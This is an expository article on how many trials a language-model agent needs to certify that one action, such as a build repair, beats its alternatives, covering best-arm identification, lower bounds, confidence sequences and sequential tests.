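# How much evidence an agent needs to certify that one action clearly beats the alternatives

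## Actions, margins and what it means to certify a winner

Best-arm identification is the statistical problem of using noisy trials to find which of several options gives the best average result. It belongs to the theory of multi-armed bandits, named after a slot machine with several arms that pay out at unknown rates. Statisticians have studied versions of the problem since the 1950s. *Pure Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Stephens, 2022) credits Bechhofer with an important turn in 1954, when Bechhofer argued that experimenters mostly want to choose a good option and have little use for a test of whether the options differ at all. Software agents built on large language models now face the same problem, since many can try an action, look at the outcome and go back to where they were.

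Suppose a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands) has broken a software build with its latest change. It can restore a saved copy of the project from the moment of the failure and choose among three repairs: pin a library to an older version, revert the latest change, or clear the cache and rebuild. It tries one, continues until the task succeeds or fails, then restores the saved copy and tries again. If pinning leads to success 60% of the time, reverting 50% and clearing the cache 30%, the agent does not know these rates and can only estimate them from its tally of successes and failures.

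Each repair is an *action*, which the bandit literature calls an *arm*. An *execution* or *sample* is one trial of an action, starting from the restored copy and ending in success or failure. The *value* of an action is its expected result, here its probability of success. The *margin* or *gap*, written Δ, is the value of the best action minus the value of a rival. Unless stated otherwise, the rival is the nearest one, so here Δ = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The *error level*, written δ, is the largest allowed probability of certifying a wrong action. A *certificate* is a declaration that a named action is best, made by a procedure whose probability of a false declaration is at most δ. This guarantee applies to the procedure over many runs. With δ = 0.05, at most one run in twenty ends in a false declaration on average, but the agent cannot tell which runs those are.

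In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a close counterpart of this case. They froze agents at 12 points of failure in command-line tasks and had three models try three recoveries from each point (retry, verify the current result, or replace the agent), with eight executions per recovery. They also proved that two actions with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 produce exactly the same pattern of wins and ties, at every number of trials, as two actions with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. This is because swapping successes and failures turns one case into the other without changing the size of the gap between the actions. A certified winner can therefore be an action that nearly always fails, provided its rival fails slightly more often.

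An action's value also depends on what the agent does next. Reverting the change may be the best repair if the agent then rewrites the feature carefully, but a poor one if it forgets to. The success probability of reverting is therefore undefined until we specify how the agent continues. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) does this by copying the environment at each decision, executing every permitted action for one turn, and letting the same frozen policy (the rule that picks all later actions) finish each copy. Tree search for language agents usually uses a continuation that takes less compute. In the version described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model proposes several candidate actions, the search executes each one, and a fast policy that always takes the model's most likely output finishes the task. The resulting averages are values under the fast policy, so the action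 that scores best could still be worse than another when the slower agent continues the task.

*Agents' Last Doubt* also proves that one run per action can rank the actions wrongly. In the build case, if the agent tries pinning and reverting once each, pinning comes out ahead 30% of the time, reverting 20%, and they tie the other 50%.

### Earning, picking and certifying

An agent that experiments with actions can have three aims, and a procedure that is good for one may be bad for another.

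It may want to earn well while it learns. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, give the example of trials on severely ill patients, where every wrong treatment harms someone. The measure here is the cumulative *regret*

$$R_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{I_t}\right),$$

where μ* is the value of the best action and $\mu_{I_t}$ the value of the action tried at trial t. Each execution of clearing the cache adds 0.3 to the regret. Their contrasting example is a face cream: the maker tests several formulas, then sells one, and only the quality of the one it sells matters. The coding agent with a saved copy is mostly in the cream maker's position, since a failed repair costs it time and computing and nothing else.

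Procedures that keep regret low are poor at the final pick when the number of trials, n, is large. They try the inferior actions as rarely as they can, about log n times, and so learn little about them. Bubeck and colleagues proved that with three or more success-or-failure actions, the expected shortfall of such a procedure's final pick shrinks at best polynomially in n, whereas trying all actions equally often makes it shrink exponentially. They also found that low-regret procedures can still pick better when n is small or moderate, and an agent limited to a few dozen executions may well be in that range.

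Under a *fixed budget*, the agent knows how many trials it has and tries to minimize the probability of picking the wrong action. Under *fixed confidence*, the agent is given a maximum error probability δ and samples until it can pick an action within that limit. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) describes the fixed-budget problem as one of allocating resources and the fixed-confidence problem as one of deciding when to stop. Only the fixed-confidence problem ends in a certificate, because a budget can run out before the evidence settles which action is best.

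Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, split a fixed-confidence procedure into three parts. A sampling rule picks the next action to try, a *stopping rule* decides from the data so far whether to stop, and a recommendation rule names the winner. The procedure is *δ-correct* (they write δ-PAC, for "probably approximately correct") if it stops and names the best action with probability at least 1 − δ on every problem in a stated class, such as all triples of success probabilities with a single highest value. Its sample complexity is the expected number of executions before it stops.

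### Picking is cheaper than proving

A certificate requires many samples because it must keep the error below δ on every problem in the class, while a pick only has to be right on the actual problem. Suppose the coding agent executes each repair 50 times and picks the one with the most successes. If pinning is better by 0.1, the agent will pick it roughly four times in five. But the agent cannot tell from its tally whether pinning is better by 0.1 or reverting is slightly better and had bad luck, and a certificate has to account for both possibilities.

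*The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) calls the number of samples needed to find a good arm the unverifiable sample complexity, and the number needed to also prove that the arm is good the verifiable sample complexity. It illustrates the difference with a row of n switches that are on up to some unknown position and off after it. A player who assumes the row has this shape can find the position by binary search in about log₂ n looks, which is 10 looks for 1,024 switches. To prove that the row has this shape, the player must look at all 1,024.

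Their bandit experiment is similar. They simulated votes on 9,061 captions from the *New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest, where each caption had some probability of a "funny" vote. The aim was to find a caption whose probability fell short of the best by no more than a *tolerance*, written ε, which is the largest shortfall one accepts as good enough. A standard certifying algorithm needed several million votes to certify a caption to within about 0.32, which is very loose on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own algorithm, which never certifies anything, settled on good captions several orders of magnitude sooner. If half of all captions are good, a handful drawn at random will probably contain a good one, but a certificate has to cover every caption because an untested one might be much better than the rest.

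Tolerance also matters when two repairs have exactly the same value. There is then no single winner to certify, and Xu and colleagues show that the tie cannot be certified either. A procedure with error level δ will declare an exact tie with probability at most δ, however long it samples, because no finite amount of data can rule out an arbitrarily small difference between the two values. Accepting any repair within ε of the best removes this difficulty.

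### Two tools

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average can stray from the value it estimates. For n independent results between 0 and 1, with expected value μ and average $\hat\mu_n$,

$$\Pr\left(|\hat\mu_n-\mu|\ge u\right)\le 2e^{-2nu^2}.$$

After 100 executions of a repair, the chance that its observed success rate differs from the true rate by 0.2 or more is below one in a thousand. For a difference of 0.1 or more, the inequality guarantees only that the chance is at most about 27%, because the difference is squared in the exponent of the bound.

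To certify a winner among the three repairs, the agent gives each one a third of δ, uses the inequality to put an interval around its success rate, and declares a winner only when one interval lies wholly above the other two. With δ = 0.05 and 50 executions per repair, each interval extends 0.22 in either direction, so the leader's observed success rate must be about 0.44 higher than each of the others', but the true margin is 0.1. Xu and colleagues use a rule of this form, which abstains whenever no action leads by enough. The next section covers how many executions a given margin requires. The inequality also applies to differences. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) pairs runs, one for each choice, and applies the inequality to the average difference within pairs. The two runs in a pair may share randomness, as long as separate pairs are independent.

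This form of the inequality holds when the number of executions is chosen in advance. If an agent instead checks after every execution and stops the first time the intervals separate, each check is another chance to make an error, and its real error probability can exceed δ. A guarantee is *anytime-valid* if it holds however often the agent checks the data and whenever it stops. Fixed-confidence procedures need anytime-valid guarantees, which require somewhat wider intervals.

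The other tool, *relative entropy* (also Kullback–Leibler divergence), measures how fast samples tell two distributions apart. For an action that succeeds with probability p, against the hypothesis that it succeeds with probability q, it equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Relative entropy is the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that one execution supplies against q when p is the truth. As Stephens explains, the total for an experiment is each action's expected number of executions times its relative entropy, summed over the actions. Until that total is large enough, no procedure can reliably behave differently in the two worlds. Relative entropy therefore shows how many samples any procedure must take, while Hoeffding's inequality shows how many are enough.

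Relative entropy depends on how high the success probabilities are as well as on the margin between them. When the true probability is 0.6, each execution supplies about 0.020 units of evidence against 0.5. When it is 0.99, each supplies about 0.081 against 0.89, four times as much for the same difference of 0.1. The difference is easier to detect when success is nearly certain because results vary less. An action with probability 0.89 would fail about 11 times in 100 executions, so a run with very few failures is soon strong evidence against that value. For results that follow a bell curve with variance σ², the relative entropy is Δ²/(2σ²), which depends on the margin but not on the level. The squared margin also appears in the standard measure of a problem's difficulty, its *hardness* H, which is the sum of 1/Δ² over all rivals. In the build case H = 1/0.1² + 1/0.3² ≈ 111, and reverting,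 the close rival, accounts for 100 of it.

### Three quantities called a margin

Work on language models uses the word "margin", or a near synonym, for at least three things. The value margin is the Δ defined above. The *vote margin* is the probability of a model's most frequent answer minus the probability of its second most frequent answer. The *score margin* is the difference between the average scores that an evaluator, often another model, gives to two actions. The three margins might look like this for the three repairs, with invented numbers.

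| Repair | Value (probability of success) | Share of the model's proposals | Evaluator's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the library | 0.60 | 0.15 | 70 |
| Revert the change | 0.50 | 0.25 | 82 |
| Clear the cache | 0.30 | 0.60 | 74 |

Pinning has the highest value, by a margin of 0.10. Clearing the cache wins the vote by 0.35, perhaps because it is the most common advice for broken builds. Reverting has the highest score, by 8 points, perhaps because the evaluator favors tidy histories. Sampling more proposals from the model would make us more certain that it proposes clearing the cache most often, but would give no evidence about whether clearing the cache works.

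In practice, each of these is sometimes used in place of value. In *Don't Overthink It* (Sethi, 2026), an agent samples a few proposals for its next action and commits if at least three quarters of them agree. Otherwise it samples more and takes the most frequent one. On a household navigation test, agreement was higher at steps in tasks that ended well, so it was informative. Yet voting over four or eight proposals gave a success rate of 36.7%, the same as always taking the most likely action. Sethi attributes this to the limits of a small model, which is plausible, but the result is also what one would expect if the votes track the model's habits more closely than the value of the actions. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) certifies a model's most frequent answer at a set error level, and states that this guarantee is distinct from correctness. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware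 LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) uses another margin, the gap between the log-probabilities that the model assigns to its top two actions. This is closest to the vote margin, since both describe the model's preferences, and the paper uses it sensibly, as a cue for when to ask for a second opinion.

*PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. From 4, 7, 8 and 8, an evaluator gives three possible next steps average scores of 82, 80 and 76. The two highest-scoring steps are dead ends, and only the step with 76 can still reach 24 (8 ÷ 8 = 1, then 7 − 1 = 6, then 4 × 6). A search that keeps only the top two steps discards it.

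### Where agents depart from the textbook

The textbook setting, as Stephens describes it, assumes a finite set of options with fixed quality, independent trials of each option, and trials that use up nothing but the budget. The build case is constructed to meet all these assumptions. Real agents depart from them in three ways.

When a model generates the candidate actions, there is no fixed list to compare. A certificate that one of the three repairs is best covers only those three, and the model might still propose a fourth that beats them all. The natural substitute for the list is the *proposal distribution* (or *reservoir*), the probability distribution from which new candidates come, such as the model's outputs in a given state. One can then ask for an action in the *top fraction*, written η, the share of that distribution that counts as good. Counting the candidates also requires deciding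 when two proposals are the same action. Sethi treats them as the same if they match after standardizing case, spacing and punctuation, but concedes that this breaks down for long outputs such as code.

Executions take time, and some cannot be repeated. If a build takes 20 minutes, 50 executions of each of three repairs take 50 hours. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a database has no saved state to restore. For such actions, *SafeCommit* (2026) has the agent first run probes with few side effects, such as checking a file's hash or staging a change without applying it. Its "certificates" declare that an action is safe to take, not that it is the best one. Even where the agent can restore the state, repeated runs may not be independent. Xu and colleagues warn that reusing random seeds can correlate a model's outputs, and correlated results carry less information than the same number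 of independent ones.

Often no test suite is available to report success or failure, so another model has to judge the result. Park and colleagues note that such a critic is imperfect and may suggest a wrong action. The evaluator's expected score can differ from the action's value by at most L, the *bias bound*. Qian and colleagues base their analysis on a bound of this kind. Unlike the noise that Hoeffding's inequality controls, this bias does not shrink as more scores are averaged.

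## Two actions: how the margin sets the number of samples

Suppose the coding agent has ruled out clearing the cache and wants to certify the better of the two remaining repairs, pinning (which succeeds 60% of the time) or reverting (50%). Any procedure for doing this requires some minimum expected number of executions, no matter how it chooses what to run next. This minimum follows from comparing the real problem with a slightly different one in which reverting is better. A δ-correct procedure must usually choose pinning in the first problem and reverting in the second, so it needs enough data to distinguish them.

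### The change-of-measure argument

Kaufmann and colleagues turn this idea into a bound using a change of measure, which means computing the probability of the same event under two probability laws.

After each execution, we add to a running score the logarithm of the ratio of the result's probability in the real problem to its probability in an alternative problem. In one such alternative, both repairs succeed about 55% of the time, with reverting slightly ahead. A success for pinning adds ln(0.60/0.55) ≈ 0.087 to the score, and a failure subtracts about 0.118. Pinning really succeeds 60% of the time, so its average gain is only about 0.005 per execution, which is the relative entropy KL(0.60, 0.55). Reverting contributes about the same.

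The procedure may choose the next repair, and the moment to stop, in any way that depends only on past results. Even so, a lemma of the statistician Abraham Wald about sums that stop at a random time gives the expected final score, L:

$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\mathbb{E}[N_1]\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_1,\nu_1')+\mathbb{E}[N_2]\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_2,\nu_2').$$

Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ count the executions of the two repairs, ν is a repair's distribution of results in the real problem, and ν′ is its distribution in the alternative problem.

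Now let $\mathcal{E}$ be the event that the procedure names pinning, with probability $\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{E})$ in the real problem and $\mathbb{P}'(\mathcal{E})$ in the alternative. The score converts one probability into the other, because $\mathbb{P}'(\mathcal{E})=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_{\mathcal{E}}\,e^{-L}]$. Since the exponential function is convex, the average score over the runs that name pinning must be at least $\ln(\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{E})/\mathbb{P}'(\mathcal{E}))$. The same holds for the runs that do not name pinning, with the complementary probabilities. Weighting the two averages by how often each kind of run occurs gives

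$$\mathbb{E}[L]\ \ge\ \mathrm{kl}\big(\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{E}),\,\mathbb{P}'(\mathcal{E})\big),$$

where kl is the relative entropy for two outcomes from the previous section. In other words, boiling the data down to a yes or no cannot create evidence that was not in the data.

A δ-correct procedure has $\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{E})\ge 1-\delta$ and $\mathbb{P}'(\mathcal{E})\le\delta$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[N_1]\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_1,\nu_1')+\mathbb{E}[N_2]\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_2,\nu_2')\ \ge\ \mathrm{kl}(\delta,1-\delta)=(1-2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

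For δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 2.65. The procedure must collect this much evidence on average, and each execution supplies about 0.005.

The inequality holds for every alternative in which reverting is better, so we can pick the one that gives the strongest bound. For results that follow a bell curve with variance σ², that means moving both values to the midpoint between them and just past each other. Each value moves by Δ/2, so each execution supplies (Δ/2)²/(2σ²) = Δ²/(8σ²), whichever repair it tries. The expected total is then at least

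$$\mathbb{E}[N_1+N_2]\ \ge\ \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,\mathrm{kl}(\delta,1-\delta).$$

Moving only one value past the other gives a bound half as large, because the hardest case to rule out is one where one repair has been a little lucky and the other a little unlucky.

Success-or-failure results have a standard deviation of at most 1/2, so σ = 1/2 gives a Gaussian approximation for them. With δ = 0.05, the bound is then about 33 executions in total at a margin of 0.40, 530 at 0.10 and 1,470 at 0.06. Cutting the margin to a quarter multiplies the number of executions by 16. Tightening the error level has a smaller effect. At a margin of 0.10, lowering δ fiftyfold, from 0.05 to 0.001, raises the bound from 530 to about 1,380, or 2.6 times as many executions. The bound applies to the average over runs, so an individual run can stop sooner.

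### Success rates near 0 or 1

The approximation is good when success rates are near one half and poor when they are near 0 or 1. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, give the exact version for two actions:

$$\mathbb{E}[N_1+N_2]\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{kl}(\delta,1-\delta)}{d_*(\mu_1,\mu_2)},\qquad d_*(\mu_1,\mu_2)=\mathrm{kl}(\mu_1,\mu_*)=\mathrm{kl}(\mu_2,\mu_*).$$

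The meeting point μ* is the success rate that is equally hard to tell apart from either action's true rate. For rates of 0.60 and 0.50, μ* is close to 0.55 and the bound is 524 executions, almost the same as the approximation's 530. With the same margin of 0.10, the bound falls to about 265 for rates of 0.90 and 0.80, and to about 101 for 0.99 and 0.89. Swapping successes and failures doesn't change the bound, so rates of 0.11 and 0.01 also give about 101.

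The difference between the Gaussian approximation and the exact bound matters most for actions that nearly always fail, since the margin between them has to be small. Suppose one repair succeeds 2% of the time and the other 1%. The approximation with σ = 1/2 gives a minimum of 53,000 executions, while the exact bound is about 3,060. That is still a large number, but an agent that used the approximation to decide whether a comparison was feasible would overestimate the minimum by a factor of 17.

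An agent only benefits from this if its stopping rule uses the success rates themselves as well as the difference between them. Kaufmann and colleagues show that a rule based only on the difference needs about (2/Δ²)·ln(1/δ) executions at small δ, whatever the success rates. They propose a *generalized likelihood-ratio* rule instead. It compares how well the data fit the best pair of separate success rates with how well they fit the best single shared rate. After t executions, split equally, the logarithm of that ratio is t times

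$$I_*(\hat\mu_1,\hat\mu_2)=h\!\left(\frac{\hat\mu_1+\hat\mu_2}{2}\right)-\frac{h(\hat\mu_1)+h(\hat\mu_2)}{2},$$

where $h(x)=-x\ln x-(1-x)\ln(1-x)$. If pinning succeeds 30 times in 50 and reverting 25 times, the statistic is about 0.51. If pinning succeeds 50 times in 50 and reverting 45 times, the difference is again five successes, but the statistic is about 3.6, seven times as much evidence.

The threshold the statistic must reach before the agent may stop is less settled in their paper. They prove δ-correctness for a threshold of $2\ln(t(\ln 3t)^2/\delta)$, which is about 22 after t = 100 executions at δ = 0.05. They conjecture that a threshold of order ln(ln(t)/δ) is enough. In simulations they used ln((ln t + 1)/δ), which is about 4.7 for the same t and δ, and the error rate stayed below δ on both problems they tried. The likelihood-ratio rule clearly beat the difference rule when the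 success rates were 0.2 and 0.1, but the two behaved almost identically at 0.51 and 0.50.

For success-or-failure results, Kaufmann and colleagues find that little is gained by departing from equal numbers of executions for the two actions. When the results are Gaussian with different noise levels, the best split is proportional to the standard deviations, and an equal split can require up to twice as many executions.

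### Why repeated checking breaks an ordinary test

The bound gives the number of executions that are necessary. To build a rule that stops with a valid certificate, we first need to know how much repeated checking increases the error probability of an ordinary test.

An ordinary test at the 5% level flags a difference when the observed gap exceeds about two standard errors. If the agent decides in advance to run each repair 500 times and checks only once, at the end, the test will wrongly flag equally good repairs about 5% of the time. But suppose the repairs are almost equally good, and the agent checks after every pair of executions and stops at the first flag. The running total of the differences is then a random walk, and its typical size after n pairs grows like √n. The test's threshold for the total also grows like √n, so the walk has another chance to cross it between 10 and 100 pairs,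 between 100 and 1,000, and so on.

The law of the iterated logarithm implies that a random walk with no drift and unit variance keeps returning to heights near $\sqrt{2n\ln\ln n}$, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n. An agent that keeps sampling will therefore eventually see a flag with probability one, even if the two repairs are equally good. As the true margin shrinks toward zero, the flag becomes almost as likely to favor the worse repair as the better one, so the error probability approaches one half.

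People who run online experiments often make this mistake. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, describe companies that continuously monitor their website tests with methods designed for a single look. Howard and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of 100,000 coin flips and tracked, as the flips accumulated, how often an interval had missed the true value at least once. Kaufmann and colleagues saw the same problem in bandit simulations. When they stopped at the threshold ln(1/δ), which suits a single look at a prearranged time, the error rate on hard problems could exceed δ.

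The remedy is a *confidence sequence*, which gives one interval for each sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these intervals contain the true value, so the guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning it holds whenever the agent stops sampling.

### A rule the agent can check after every execution

The simplest confidence sequence needs only Hoeffding's inequality and some bookkeeping. Give each action, after n executions of it, an interval of radius

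$$u(n)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(4n(n+1)/\delta\big)}{2n}}$$

around its observed success rate. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that this one interval misses the true value by $2e^{-2nu(n)^2}=\delta/(2n(n+1))$. The fractions 1/(n(n+1)) add up to exactly 1 over all n, so the probability that an action's interval *ever* misses is at most δ/2. For both actions together it is at most δ.

The agent alternates between the two repairs and stops when their observed success rates differ by more than 2u(n), which means the intervals do not overlap. The repair with the higher observed rate is then better, unless one of the intervals fails to contain the true success rate, which happens in at most a fraction δ of runs.

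With δ = 0.05 and a margin of 0.10, 2u(n) falls to 0.10 at about n = 4,200, so the agent typically needs about 4,200 executions of each repair. An unlucky agent may need up to about 19,300 of each. Both observed rates can be off by u(n) in the direction that narrows the gap between them, so the analysis guarantees a stop only once 4u(n) is below the margin. The lower bound was 530 executions in total, or 265 per repair, so even the typical number is about sixteen times the lower bound.

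### Where the excess comes from

The factor of sixteen is the product of two and eight.

The factor of two comes from giving each repair its own interval. Separate intervals protect against both observed rates being wrong by the full radius in opposite directions at once, which is much less likely than either error alone. The difference between two independent averages has a standard deviation √2 times that of one average, but adding the two radii treats it as 2 times. Because the number of executions depends on the square of the radius, this doubles the executions needed. An agent can avoid the doubling by putting a single interval around the difference.

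The factor of eight comes from dividing the error level δ among all possible sample sizes. At n = 4,200 the logarithm in u(n) is about 21.1. Of this, ln(1/δ) contributes about 3.0, the constant 4 contributes 1.4, and n(n+1), which comes from dividing δ, contributes the remaining 16.7. The division is wasteful because it treats the checks after 4,200 and 4,201 executions as separate chances of error, when they use nearly the same data. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) shows the same waste for results with occasional extreme values. A confidence sequence that split the error level over all times needed 880 samples to show that a mean was above zero, while one designed for continuous checking needed 246.

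A better method covers all sample sizes with one inequality. Let $S_n$ be a sum of n independent results with mean zero and variance 1. If the results are normally distributed, $\exp(\lambda S_n-\lambda^2 n/2)$ is the likelihood ratio for mean λ against mean zero. Its expected value is 1 for every n when the true mean is zero. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative quantity of this kind ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, so δ does not have to be divided among sample sizes.

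The remaining difficulty is that the agent does not know which λ to use. The *method of mixtures* averages the likelihood ratio over many values of λ, weighted by a bell curve of variance 1/ρ. The average still has expected value 1, and it reaches 1/δ exactly when

$$|S_n|\ \ge\ \sqrt{(n+\rho)\,\ln\frac{n+\rho}{\rho\,\delta^2}}.$$

The same boundary is valid for bounded results, such as successes and failures, if the agent scales them by the largest variance they could have. The agent fixes ρ in advance, and this choice determines the sample sizes at which the boundary is tightest.

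The table compares rules for a margin of 0.10 at δ = 0.05. Each figure is the total number of executions across both repairs at which the expected difference reaches the rule's threshold. The number needed in an actual run varies around that figure.

| Rule | Executions in total |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for any δ-correct rule (Gaussian, σ = 1/2) | 530 |
| Mixture on the difference, ρ = 50 | 920 |
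| Mixture on the difference, ρ = 1 | 1,240 |
| Closed-form interval of Howard and colleagues, on the difference | 1,690 |
| Explicit threshold of Kaufmann and colleagues | 1,880 |
| Error level split over all n, on the difference | 3,600 |
| Error level split over all n, one interval per repair | 8,400 |

So a well-chosen rule needs less than twice the minimum number of samples, while the simplest valid one needs sixteen times the minimum. The improvement requires a more careful calculation but no extra assumptions about the repairs. Choosing ρ badly has a comparatively small effect. An agent that sets it to 1, without considering how long it will sample, needs about a third more samples than one that sets it to 50.

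In the two rows that use thresholds from Howard and colleagues and from Kaufmann and colleagues, the thresholds grow with the iterated logarithm ln ln n, the slowest growth possible. The mixture's thresholds grow with ln n, so they must eventually become looser than the other two, but this does not happen at this margin. All these boundaries share the same total allowance for error, so a boundary that is tighter later must be looser early on, as *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) points out. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) calls the iterated-logarithm rate mostly of theoretical interest at achievable sample sizes. Howard and colleagues recommend using their own closed-form version in practice only when a simple formula is vital. Their computed mixtures keep the interval within twice the width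 of an ordinary single-look interval across five orders of magnitude in sample size.

All the rules in the table assume the largest variance a success-or-failure result can have, so they miss the reduction in sample size that the exact bound allows when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. Likelihood-ratio rules achieve much of this reduction. So do the intervals in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), which adapt to the variance in the data and are tighter than Hoeffding-type intervals even at small sample sizes.

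### When the margin is known in advance

Sequential testing began with an easier problem. In 1945 Wald considered how to choose between two fully specified hypotheses. In the build case, one might be "pinning succeeds 60% of the time and reverting 50%", and the other would swap the two rates. His *sequential probability ratio test* multiplies together the likelihood ratios from the results so far and stops when the product is high enough or low enough. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer samples on average.

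The extra knowledge lowers the number of executions that the change-of-measure bound requires. Without it, the alternative could place the repairs' values just past the midpoint, so each value had to move by only Δ/2. Now the only alternative is to swap the two values, which moves each by the full Δ. In the Gaussian case, each execution is therefore four times as informative, and the bound on the expected total falls to (2σ²/Δ²)·kl(δ, 1−δ). At a margin of 0.10 and δ = 0.05, this is about 133 executions instead of 530.

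Partial knowledge buys part of the saving. Suppose the agent knows only that the margin, whichever way it points, is at least some $\Delta_{\min}$. The nearest alternative then has reverting ahead by $\Delta_{\min}$, and the same calculation gives

$$\mathbb{E}[N_1+N_2]\ \ge\ \frac{8\sigma^2}{(\Delta+\Delta_{\min})^2}\,\mathrm{kl}(\delta,1-\delta).$$

With a true margin of 0.10 and a guaranteed minimum of 0.05, the bound is about 236.

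If the agent assumes too large a margin, its error probability will be higher than intended. Suppose it runs Wald's test for a margin of 0.10, stopping when the likelihood ratio reaches 19 to 1 in either direction, which gives an error probability of about 5% if the assumption holds. If the true margin Δ differs from the assumed margin $\Delta_0$, the error probability is approximately $1/(1+19^{\Delta/\Delta_0})$. At a true margin of 0.05 this is 19%, and at 0.02 it is 36%. The test still stops and selects an action, and its output doesn't show that the 5% no longer applies. A rule for an unknown margin needs four times as many samples at the lower bound, but its error level does not depend on a guess.

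Knowing the margin also affects whether stopping early saves samples. With fully specified hypotheses, Kaufmann and colleagues note that a test with a fixed sample size needs about (8σ²/Δ²)·ln(1/δ) samples, four times as many as Wald's test. When the values are unknown, that advantage disappears. For Gaussian results with equal variances, the best sequential procedure and the best fixed-budget procedure both need (8σ²/Δ²)·ln(1/δ) samples to leading order. In their simulations, sequential procedures needed about twice as many samples as fixed-budget ones to reach the same actual error rate. But with a sequential procedure, the agent doesn't have to know the margin to choose a sample size, because the procedure stops early on easy problems and continues on hard ones.

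### Farrell's iterated-logarithm cost

Not knowing the margin has one more cost, which appears only when margins become very small. The bound of (8σ²/Δ²)·kl(δ, 1−δ) suggests that a procedure could scale exactly as 1/Δ² at a fixed error level. In 1964 R. H. Farrell proved that this is impossible. Jamieson, Malloy and colleagues (2013), in *lil' UCB*, restate the result for two actions whose results have variance 1. If a procedure keeps its error below δ for every nonzero margin, then

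$$\limsup_{\Delta\to 0}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_\Delta[T]}{\Delta^{-2}\ln\ln\Delta^{-2}}\ \ge\ 2-4\delta,$$

where T is the number of executions.

They explain this with the random walk again. A margin of Δ makes the total difference drift upward by Δ per step, so the drift adds up to tΔ after t steps. A walk without drift reaches heights of about $\sqrt{2t\ln\ln t}$ by chance, so the drift can be distinguished from chance only once tΔ exceeds this. Solving for t gives about $2\Delta^{-2}\ln\ln\Delta^{-2}$.

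*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves a much more general version, and its proof shows where the iterated logarithm comes from. Suppose a test stops only to announce that the margin is positive, and the possible margins are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. For each margin Δ, an efficient test must usually stop within a window of sample sizes that starts at around 1/Δ². If the margins are far enough apart, these windows do not overlap. Now suppose the true margin is zero. The test could stop wrongly in any of the windows, and the probabilities of doing so must add up to at most δ. With k windows, a typical window gets only δ/k, and stopping inside it takes on the order of ln(k/δ)/Δ² executions. The number of windows down to a margin of Δ grows roughly like ln(1/Δ), so ln k grows like the iterated logarithm, ln ln(1/Δ). The simple rule above allocated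 a separate chance of error to every n, but a test only needs to allocate one to each scale.

In practice the iterated logarithm hardly matters. When the margin shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, 1/Δ² grows by a factor of 10,000, while ln ln(1/Δ²) grows only from 1.5 to 2.6. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) finds that the iterated logarithm cannot be avoided, but that a tester can set the smallest margin of interest extremely low and still have a usable threshold. A test can also work well when the margin is unknown. *Sequential Nonparametric Testing with the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (2015) gives a test for a biased coin that stops about as early as possible, whatever the bias is.

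Farrell's bound is also a worst-case bound, whereas the change-of-measure bound applies to every problem. A procedure can be tuned to do well at one particular small margin by using more of its error allowance there, but it then does worse at others. Chen and Li (2016) observe in *Open Problem* that this prevents any procedure from being best on every problem at once, even with two actions. Agrawal and colleagues also construct a case where the extra samples are not needed, because the first result already reveals which scale the problem belongs to. The first result gives no such information to an agent comparing two repairs by their successes and failures.

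### Why an exact tie cannot be certified

As the margin shrinks toward zero, the number of executions needed grows without limit. No amount of sampling can certify a margin of exactly zero. Xu and colleagues give a short proof.

Suppose the procedure can announce that pinning is best, that reverting is best, or that the two are exactly tied. The probability of a false announcement must be at most δ on every problem, however small the margin. Suppose also that both repairs succeed 50% of the time, and that in a series of nearby problems pinning succeeds slightly more often, with margins of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on.

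In each of the nearby problems, announcing a tie is an error, so for any N the procedure announces one within the first N executions with probability at most δ. The probability of each possible sequence of N results changes continuously with the success rates. As the margin goes to zero, the probability of announcing a tie within N executions therefore approaches its value in the tied problem, which must also be at most δ. Since this holds for every N, the probability that the procedure announces a tie at any finite time in the tied problem is at most δ.

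With 1,000 executions in total, the probability of any given announcement differs by less than 0.02 between an exact tie at 50% and a margin of 0.001 centered on 50%. More executions would distinguish those two cases, but a smaller margin, such as 0.00001, would then be hard to distinguish from a tie.

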